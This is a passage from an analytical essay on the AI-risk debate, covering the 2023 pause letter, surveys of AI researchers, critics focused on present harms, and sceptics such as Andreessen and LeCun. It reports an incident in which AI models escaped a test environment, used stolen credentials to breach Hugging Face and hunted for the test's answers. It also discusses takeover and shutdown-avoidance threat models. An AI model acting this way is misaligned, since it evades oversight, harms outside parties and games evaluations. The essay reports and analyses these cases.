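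Bubeck and colleagues admitted that their method was informal, and outsiders could not repeat it on the same early version of GPT-4. Their examples showed the breadth of the model's abilities but not how often it failed, because the researchers chose them. The model's weakness in planning also bears directly on step 3. Still, the paper became the best-known source for the first step of the argument. When campaigners wrote that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", they cited the paper and OpenAI's own technical report, so the evidence for pausing the leading companies came largely from those companies and their investors.

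### The warnings of spring 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter was dated 22 March and reached the newspapers a week later. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key actors, and that governments should impose one if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside experts would audit them. Other AI research could continue.

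The letter's signatories objected mainly to a race to build "digital minds" that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied, "That point is now." Their other demands included new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

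The letter was about more than existential risk. The first two of its four questions concerned propaganda and the automation of jobs, and the other two concerned minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and the loss of control of civilisation. Its references include *GPTs are GPTs* as well as books on superintelligence. Critics still said that it drew attention away from present harms.

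The institute's page shows 31,810 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed, as did Daron Acemoglu, who later forecast only a tiny gain in productivity from AI, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of large language models. People could sign because they were worried about jobs or elections, without expecting machines to take over. The list also included false names at first, because the letter circulated before its planned release and pranksters added signatures.

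Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. Writing in TIME on 29 March, he argued that the danger lay in AI smarter than people, and that a laboratory might cross that threshold without noticing. He expected such a system, if built under anything like present conditions, to kill everyone on Earth. He argued that it could do so without hating people, because it would have other uses for the atoms in their bodies.

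He argued that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities, and that making a superhuman system safe could take at least half as long. Researchers normally learn from failures, but he believed nobody would survive a failure with superhuman AI to try again. He therefore wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, a limit on computing power that would fall over time, and tracking of every graphics chip sold. He said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. He later denied proposing nuclear first strikes, and did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

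Yudkowsky compared humanity's position to that of a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. The comparison shows how he could be confident of the result without predicting the moves. But Stockfish is an opponent because programmers built it to win at chess, and the comparison assumes that a superhuman AI would be an opponent too. That assumption depends on steps 4 and 5, which he supports mostly by noting that no one knows how to make an AI care about people. This is a good reason to worry, but a weaker reason for near-certainty.

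Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make chatbots possible, announced at the start of May that he had left Google. He no longer thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", according to Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) gives his reasons. Hinton estimated that the technology behind ChatGPT had no more than a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the brain. Yet he said GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person, so it might have a better way of learning. He also said digital systems could share what they learned with one another almost instantly.

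Hinton's point about sharing is strong because copies of a model are identical, unlike people's brains. His comparison of connections is less convincing. He could only estimate GPT-4's size, and the model had trained on vastly more text than anyone could read, which may explain its knowledge without a better method of learning. Hamilton also reports Hinton's view that such systems learn new things very quickly once trained, while OpenAI listed among GPT-4's limitations that it "does not learn from experience". Both can be true, because a model can use new information within one conversation and lose it afterwards.

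Hinton's fears included false images and text, lost jobs, and governments using AI in war. He left a senior post at Google so that he could speak without considering the effect on the company, though he added that it had "acted very responsibly", according to Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google*. His resignation made it hard to dismiss his warnings as a sales pitch. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported his view that scientists should be sure they can control AI before they expand it further.

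On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk. Its single sentence called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton, Bengio and more than 100 other professors of AI signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The AI researcher David Krueger had suggested limiting the statement to a single sentence because a longer letter would lose supporters. This approach succeeded in attracting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had complained that the pause letter lacked technical detail, and Bill Gates, who had declined to sign that letter. In Entman's terms, the statement identified a problem without a cause, a culprit or a remedy, and the people building the technology could sign it without agreeing to change anything. It showed that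 many leading experts took the risk of extinction seriously, but it included no probability or supporting argument.

### What AI researchers believed

Signatures record only the people who agree, so they can't show what a whole profession thinks. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and they reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). About 15% of those contacted responded, or 2,778 researchers.

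The survey asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 5%. Other respondents answered a version that specified people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and their median was 10%. A third version, limited to 100 years, had a median of 5%.

Those answers are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them combined. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to picture. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Newspapers could choose a mild or an alarming number from the same survey. Anyone who quoted the medians as the chance of extinction alone also left out that the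 question covered humanity surviving without power.

Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. For the similar question of when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2116. Respondents evidently did not have settled forecasts, and publishing machine learning papers does not train people to make predictions. The response rate was 15%, and the most worried researchers may also have been more willing to answer. It is safer to conclude that a large share of those who replied did not dismiss the risk. About two-thirds still thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

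Specialists agreed more closely about precautions. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98% wanted AGI developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 93% thought developers should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous ones. The open letter instead called for a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4, regardless of test results.

### Objections and replies

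Many people objected that GPT-4 was nowhere near having the abilities the argument required. ARC's result supports this objection, as does the finding by OpenAI's security testers that GPT-4 could explain some software flaws but "performed poorly" at writing programs to exploit them. Proponents replied that the argument concerned later systems, and that it would be too late to act once a dangerous one existed.

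By 2026 the objection was much weaker. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. They had found an unknown software flaw that let them reach the open internet, and had used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they were looking for the answers to the security test they were taking. The models acted on their own over many steps and got around restrictions to reach a goal, as steps 3 to 5 predict. But the goal was a high score, and Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself. The incident is much better evidence for those steps than anything GPT-4 did, but it was still far from a permanent loss of control.

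A second group of critics pointed out that nobody had defined "general" or "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute suggested measuring models by the amount of computation used to train them, and pausing training runs above some threshold. Regulators could in principle check this amount, but in March 2023 only OpenAI knew how much computation GPT-4 had used, so its rivals could not have told whether they had used more. The amount of computation is also a poor guide to particular abilities, and better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount.

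Enforcement was harder still, because the letter called for a verifiable pause without explaining who would verify it. The institute argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they can't control. But it accepted that the measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A pause short enough to protect a company's lead was therefore too short to complete those measures, and its main value would have been to create political will. The institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. Scientists there agreed on rules for recombinant DNA experiments after a voluntary halt, but they had far less money at stake because the biotechnology industry hardly existed yet. Yudkowsky proposed enforcement by military force, which few governments would have considered.

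Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised a different objection in hindsight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because there was little to do with the extra time. He argued that the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, and he compared studying them for such dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is persuasive about laboratory research, but it overlooks the other half of the letter, which concerned regulators, audits and ways of tracking computing power. Those measures did not depend on having a dangerous model to study, and in July 2026 employees of AI companies were still writing that the world lacked the tools for a coordinated slowdown.

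### From "pause" to "pace"

No pause followed the 2023 letter. Altman said that April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but this was the company's own schedule, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Developers spent heavily on the infrastructure for larger models. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific agreement that developers could build it safely. That statement has 134,015 signatures.

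Amodei had never been part of that campaign. In January 2026 he wrote that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and had often sounded like religion or science fiction. But he also wrote, in a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" in 2026 than in 2023.

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors faster than people can understand them. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 names by 2 August.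 In a response quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the aim and wrote that the world might one day need to slow AI progress.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the means to slow down later. In that respect the signatories wanted less than the 2023 campaigners, but they were the people building the systems. They now said publicly that companies might welcome a slowdown if their rivals were bound by it too, which the Future of Life Institute had only guessed in 2023. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman, long a supporter of faster progress, as saying "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare.

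Amodei turned the idea into a plan in September. Each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first part. Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and because a more capable group of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face incident could cause catastrophic damage. He forecast that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet's infrastructure, though no model has done this.

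In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raised a version of an old objection to the plan. Karpf agreed that commercial competition made the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. A leader gains from rules that keep every company in its current position, and Karpf doubted that the industry should regulate itself at all. In the next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) partly addressed these objections by proposing legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement and the pace of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might then build it first.

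Anthropic's conduct is an example of how much a company will do alone. Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps to build its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, though it may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Earlier that month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before. The training delay was at least six weeks, about a quarter of the pause campaigners had asked every laboratory to make in 2023.

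## The view that present harms mattered most

The pause letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Within days, the paper's listed authors publicly rejected the letter, arguing that the danger came from what companies were already doing with AI. Their paper is the main source of that view.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big, beginning with the harm to the environment. Earlier research had estimated that one training procedure, which included an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. That was an extreme case, but training a model called BERT a single time still took about as much energy as a flight across America. They also asked who would suffer the harm. People in the Maldives,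 for example, may lose their country to the sea, and nobody was building similar models in their language, Dhivehi.

Bigger models also need more text than anyone can check. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. In 2016, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can make such an imbalance worse. The builders of another large collection discarded every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual, and so also lost pages by and for LGBTQ people. Bender and colleagues advised developers to collect only as much text as they could afford to document.

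"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its description of a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probability ("stochastic" means random) but "without any reference to meaning". In conversation, people work out what the other person knows and intends. Out of habit, they do the same with a model's text and find a meaning that nobody put there. Fluent text can therefore enter a discussion with no person or organisation answerable for its truth. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The case predates GPT-3, but more fluent software could have made the error even harder to spot.

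Bender and colleagues argued that developers could study a model's likely uses even if it had too many uses for them to consider every possible victim. They suggested a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to the causes.

### The answer to the pause letter

On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) answered the open letter calling for a pause on AI development with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. In its opening summary, they wrote that the harms are "real and present" and follow from the acts of people and corporations. They named three: the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also denied that the race to build bigger models was inevitable,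 calling it "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive" in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

They argued that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders" (quoted in Axbom, 2023). They wanted laws that would make companies label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted to give a say to the people most affected, such as migrants at automated borders, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering a model's worst output.

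The statement by Gebru and colleagues was partly unfair to the letter. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, but its first question was about propaganda, and they endorsed its call for watermarks. They were right that the letter left out data workers and artists. They blamed this neglect on longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to people who may live in the far future.

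Margaret Mitchell, one of the four and a former head of ethical AI research at Google, said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the letter also cited, told Reuters that AI could worsen dangers such as climate change without reaching human-level intelligence. On that view, even people worried mainly about catastrophe had reason to examine existing systems.

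### *Nature* and the low bar

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today. They called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and not constructive. Their argument relied on the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms.

Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied within a month that people can worry about two things at once. Both had an interest in the subject, as a former academic director and the current director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, developed their second objection, which was about how probable a catastrophe must be before it deserves attention. The worse the possible outcome, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.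 If *p* is the probability of a disaster, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of taking precautions, a simple version of the rule is to take the risk seriously when

$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

Price's main example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than 1 launch in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price called commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill eight billion people. The expected loss at that rate would still be 800 lives.

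A rule like this could forbid almost anything, because someone can always imagine a bigger disaster. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging. Price answered that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Even if the median answer of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be 1 in 20,000.

Price's argument refutes the advice to stop talking about the risk, and it doesn't depend on longtermism, since the eight billion people are alive now. But it is little help in deciding how to divide a research budget or a parliament's time. Price recommended a "joined-up approach" that covers both kinds of risk, and relied on experts to say which remote dangers are credible. The companies' critics would reply that many of these experts work for the companies.

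### A system with no stated purpose

Alex Hanna of DAIR and Emily Bender listed present harms in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American. These included wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers of their wages. They added that employers were laying people off and rehiring them at lower pay to correct a machine's output. Many of these harms came from narrow systems, such as face recognition, and predated ChatGPT, so Hanna and Bender's case that AI was dangerous didn't depend on general-purpose models.

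Generality mattered to this group because it made testing harder and responsibility easier to avoid. A bank can test a loan model by comparing its predictions with who repaid. A chatbot has no equivalent test because nobody has said what it is for. European product law relies heavily on a product's intended purpose, and Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared fitting general-purpose models into that framework with forcing a square peg into a round hole.

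The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, made this case to European lawmakers in April 2023. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, Kak, Myers West and colleagues (2023) objected to a draft rule that would have exempted a model's maker from its duties if the maker's instructions excluded all high-risk uses and the maker had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. They compared such disclaimers to privacy notices, which rarely tell people how companies use their data. More than 50 people and organisations signed the paper, according to the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*.

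They named screening job applications as one high-risk use. Suppose a software firm rents a language model from a large AI company and builds a tool that scores applicants. An employer buys the tool, and a well-qualified woman gets a low score and no interview. The table illustrates the brief's argument by applying it to four possible causes of the low score. It does not describe any country's employment law.

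| Cause of the low score | Who is best placed to fix it | Who answers if the disclaimer holds | Who answers on AI Now's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned from its training text to link women with junior jobs | Model's maker | Software firm and employer | Model's maker |
| The tool's instructions penalise career breaks | Software firm | Software firm | Software firm |
| The model invents a gap in her work history, and the tool has no check for this | Maker and software firm | Software firm and employer | Maker and software firm |
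| The employer rejects everyone below a cut-off without reading the applications | Employer | Employer | Employer |

The disclaimer shifts responsibility only for faults that begin in the model, and it shifts it to firms that can't inspect the training data. The applicant is even worse off. Bender and colleagues had warned in 2021 that bias in a system that classifies people is largely invisible to both its user and the people being classified.

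A good overall test score might not reveal the problem either. If the tool judges 97% of applications correctly for a group that makes up 90% of applicants, and 77% for everyone else, its overall accuracy is 95%, even though its error rate is nearly eight times as high for the smaller group.

Kak and colleagues went too far when they wrote that firms further down the chain cannot effectively reduce these risks. Even without training data, the software firm could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and withdraw the tool if the scores differed. But every firm that builds on the model would have to repeat this test, and most could detect the fault without being able to fix it at its source.

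Asking the maker to test a model before release also poses a problem. Bender and colleagues had argued that one can judge bias only in a particular social setting, which the maker of a general-purpose model doesn't yet know. Kak and colleagues accepted that there was no settled way to evaluate such models, and warned against tests that would become a box-ticking exercise. It was therefore easier for them to ask for documentation, broad scrutiny and legal responsibility than to require models to pass a set test. Mitchell made similar demands in her testimony to American senators, *Oversight of AI* (Mitchell, 2024), under headings that included foresight, due diligence and transparency.

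The two camps were closer on regulating general-purpose models than their public quarrel suggested. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, also recommended in *FLI AI Act Trilogues* (2023) that the EU AI Act cover these models, with outside assessments and fewer loopholes.

### Did talk of extinction serve the companies?

Critics also argued that extinction received attention because the companies gained from it. *Nature*'s editors wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Critics made three separate accusations, and the evidence for them differs.

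Brian Merchant argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023) that talk of AI's dangers advertises the product. Frightening customers, he wrote, is no problem for a company that sells "the fearsome power that your service promises" (quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*). In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) examined company websites, statements by technology leaders and *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. He concluded that the apocalyptic story drew as much attention as possible to chatbots and pushed aside questions about who owned the models and data. He acknowledged that he had not measured investment, so his study is better evidence about the rhetoric than about how much money it brought in.

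According to openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the "PR stunt" theory was "demonstrably false" because the worry predates OpenAI and Anthropic by decades. He acknowledged that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. The companies therefore did not invent the worry, but they could still have found it useful.

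*Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a big tech conspiracy?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia mostly played down the danger. The warnings came from the specialised AI companies. This is evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but weaker evidence against one among the specialised companies, which depended more on investors' belief in what AI would become.

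Critics argued that warnings of extinction moved blame from firms to machines. The Independent's *The real reason companies are warning* objected that the extinction statement of May 2023 made the risks seem "inevitable and naturally occurring", as if its signatories were not choosing to build the technology. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the next day, argued that company leaders who thought their current or next systems might kill everyone should shut down their data centres.

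The accusation fits the one-sentence statement, which named no culprit, but it fits the pause letter poorly, because the letter blamed a race between laboratories and asked for legal liability. Krueger told the committee that the executives wanted someone to defuse the race but generally did not believe it was possible. That explains why a frightened company might keep building data centres, though Anthropic's training delay in 2026 shows that a company can slow down alone. People can also describe what a machine did and still hold its maker responsible, as they do when a car's brakes fail.

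Critics argued that focusing on distant threats leads to rules that suit AI companies. One version of this argument is that it leads to hardly any rules. A writer in Undark argued that repairing present harms takes staff and money, while nobody could say what reducing the risk of extinction would involve. Hanna and Bender called the voluntary promises that AI companies made to President Biden in summer 2023 "toothless".

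The other version is that fear produces rules so expensive that only large companies can afford to follow them. A $2 million audit is 0.02% of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, and 40% for one with $5 million. This gives large companies a real advantage, but AI Now's proposals would too, since documentation and legal responsibility cost money whatever fear inspired them.

California's bill SB 1047 is a partial test of whether big technology companies spread fear in order to get regulation. The bill was aimed at catastrophic harm and would have required safety testing and made large developers legally liable. Bareis took it as a sign of how much influence the "doomsday apologists" had gained, but he also reported that big technology companies lobbied against it. If they had spread fear to get such rules, they should have welcomed the bill, though they could still have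 wanted weaker rules.

None of these arguments about motive can show whether the danger is real. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this reply, and it is correct because a company can profit from a true warning.

### What later models changed

Hanna and Bender wrote that language models had no understanding of text, "let alone the ability to reason", and compared them to the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers questions at random. Bender (2024) argued that this is because language pairs forms with meanings, but the models train only on forms and cannot learn what the training data does not contain.

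Later progress made the practical part of this claim outdated. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems using a previously unknown software flaw. Hanna and Bender had reasonably objected that nobody could check whether GPT-4 solved new problems while OpenAI kept its training data secret, but no training document could have described a flaw that nobody had discovered.

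The description of the models was also out of date. ChatGPT was trained on people's rankings of responses as well as on text, and GPT-4 could take in images. Whether such systems understand anything depends partly on what "understand" means. But the accusation of false advertising became much weaker once the models could do so much of what their makers had promised.

Most of the harms critics listed could occur even with more capable models. A more capable hiring tool can still inherit a bias, and its explanations may be more convincing. Newer models make false statements less often, but far more people use them. If the error rate halves while use grows tenfold, people will encounter five times as many errors.

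There is also some evidence of harm to wages. Apollo found slower wage growth in occupations with heavy AI use, which fits Hanna and Bender's warning about lower-paid work, though AI may not have caused it. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute made wages a central complaint in its *Trump's Artificial Intelligence Action Plan Is Already Stirring Debate*, along with damage to the environment and community health. The critics' fear of concentrated power also looks better founded, since by 2026 the chief executives of a few companies were proposing how fast the whole field should move.

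Some researchers had doubted from the start that one had to choose between addressing AI's current problems and preventing extinction. In the TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argued that work on the current problems could also help prevent extinction. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* later advised policymakers to spend most of their time on urgent risks while learning about the existential one.

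The Hugging Face breach belonged to both categories because it matched predictions about loss of control and harmed a company outside the test. Hugging Face's policy director had signed the AI Now brief three years earlier.

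## The view that the fears were overblown

People who feared losing control of AI and people who stressed present harms both wanted governments to restrain AI companies. Others thought the alarm was the bigger mistake. The investor Marc Andreessen based his case on the history of technology, while Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, argued that language models lacked the abilities a dangerous machine would need. Scholars who study how inventions spread had another reason for calm, since general-purpose technologies take decades to change an economy.

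### Andreessen and the accelerationists

A week after the statement on extinction, Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) replied to the people he called "doomers". Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

He credited human intelligence with raising living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years, and argued that AI would add to it by giving every child a patient tutor and every scientist an assistant. He argued that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet had each set off a moral panic, in which fear spreads through a society and inflates what may be a reasonable concern. He accepted that some technologies had done real damage, so a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to fear.

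Andreessen then discussed five fears and rejected four of them. He argued that AI would not kill everyone, because it isn't alive and has no goals, and that controls on harmful output would grow into censorship. He said machines would not cause mass unemployment, because cheaper goods leave people with money to spend on other things, which creates new jobs. He also argued that the owners of AI would not keep all the gains, because a company earns the most by selling to everybody, and Microsoft and Google already offered free chatbots.

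He accepted that AI would help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, but thought existing laws and defensive uses of AI could deal with them. He thought the greatest risk was China overtaking the West, so he wanted Americans to drive AI into their economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can".

Effective accelerationists, a loose movement that formed on social media in 2022, also wanted rapid development and described the risks as minimal. Andreessen agreed only partly, since he took misuse and Chinese dominance seriously. But he was as morally confident as they were, and called the development and spread of AI "a moral obligation".

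Andreessen also had money at stake. Guzman (2023) noted in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'* that AI was central to many of the start-ups he invested in, and he ended his essay by promising that his firm would back as many AI engineers as it could. He divided supporters of regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in it, and "Bootleggers", who profit from it. The names come from the American ban on alcohol, which devout Christians supported on moral grounds and illegal sellers profited from. He wrote that anyone paid to spread panic about AI was probably a Bootlegger. By the same test, an investor who earns more when nobody regulates AI is also suspect, so the test can't settle who is right.

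The argument from history depends on which cases one counts. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted harm from a technology, and why the Pessimists Archive, the record of past panics that Andreessen cited, left such people out. In the 1920s, for example, public-health scientists correctly warned against adding lead to petrol. Slow Boring's *The techno-optimist's fallacy* made a similar complaint about a manifesto Andreessen published later in 2023, which listed six inventions that had solved human problems. Five of them routinely save lives, but the sixth was the internet, listed as a cure for isolation. History is an even poorer guide to extinction, because people can look back only on technologies that did not kill everyone.

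Andreessen's claim that a machine has no goals because it isn't alive is weaker still. A chess program isn't alive, but it plays to win. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, they were trying to get the answers to a test. Andreessen had a better point when he asked what testable hypothesis the doomers could offer. The Alignment Research Center had just tested one such hypothesis, that GPT-4 could copy itself, and the result favoured Andreessen.

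His reasoning about jobs is standard long-run economics, but it doesn't show how long displaced workers must wait for the new jobs or whether they will get them. He also predicted higher wages. Apollo's wage figures suggest the opposite, though AI may not have been the cause.

### LeCun and the missing abilities

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023. That June he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", according to Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. Meta had an interest in the question too, since it was about to release Llama 2 for others to adapt, and limits on powerful models could have prevented the release.

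Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the fears were overblown mainly because of the models' technical limits. ZDNET's *LLMs aren't even as smart as dogs, says Meta's AI chief scientist* reports his view that the models couldn't understand reality because they learned only from language, and most human knowledge has little to do with language. In remarks covered by Business Insider's *Chatbots like ChatGPT aren't as smart as dogs or cats yet* (2023), he said they could not learn to load a dishwasher or reason as a child could. He restated the point in 2024 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, saying that an intelligent system must understand the physical world and have "persistent memory, the ability to reason, and the ability to plan". He said language models had none of these abilities, or had them only in a very limited form.

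LeCun also doubted that a more intelligent machine would want to take over. He called that fear "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends' *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*.

The evidence of 2023 mostly supported LeCun's doubts about AI's abilities, since GPT-4 planned badly and did not learn from experience. But Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told American senators that recent advances had led many top researchers, "including us three" (Hinton, LeCun and Bengio), to revise their estimates of when AI would reach broad human-level competence. On this account, LeCun had also been surprised by the pace of progress, but disagreed with the other two about what it meant.

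In a public debate a month earlier, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark had argued that AI research posed an existential threat, while LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had argued that it did not. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67% of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark before it began.

By 2026, LeCun's claims about reasoning and planning were out of date, since the Hugging Face breach had required the models behind it to do both. His claim about memory was still partly right, because although agents can keep notes in files and read them later, the underlying model usually doesn't change as it works.

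His point about the physical world has held up best. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), economists surveyed nearly 14,000 American workers between August 2025 and May 2026 and found no reported use of AI for driving trucks or collecting specimens from patients. But the survey only measured how workers use AI, and engineers have since connected language models to robots.

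In the interview *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, LeCun still argues that language models are useful but fundamentally limited. He favours "world models", which learn from video and spatial data and can plan, reason and remember. But if he succeeds in building them, machines will have the abilities whose absence was supposed to be reassuring. He would then have to rely on his other claim, that machines have no urge to dominate. People who feared losing control, however, assumed only that a system with almost any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off, even without such an urge.

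### AI as a normal technology

LeCun's case gets weaker as models improve, but the argument that new technology spreads slowly can hold even if models get much better, because it is about the people and organisations that use them.

In 2023, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding was among those closest to the argument that AI would spread slowly through the economy. He testified alongside Yann LeCun at that year's Senate Intelligence Committee hearing, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*. Ding's research linked national power to a country's capacity to spread inventions through its economy. In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the slow-spread argument into a full reply to the fears about AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

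They began with the economists' concept of a general-purpose technology. Electricity and the internet transformed societies, and Narayanan and Kapoor call both of them "normal", so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They divide the path from laboratory to economy into four steps:

1. **Invention:** researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model.
2. **Innovation:** developers turn it into products, such as an AI code editor.
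3. **Adoption:** a person or firm decides to use a product.
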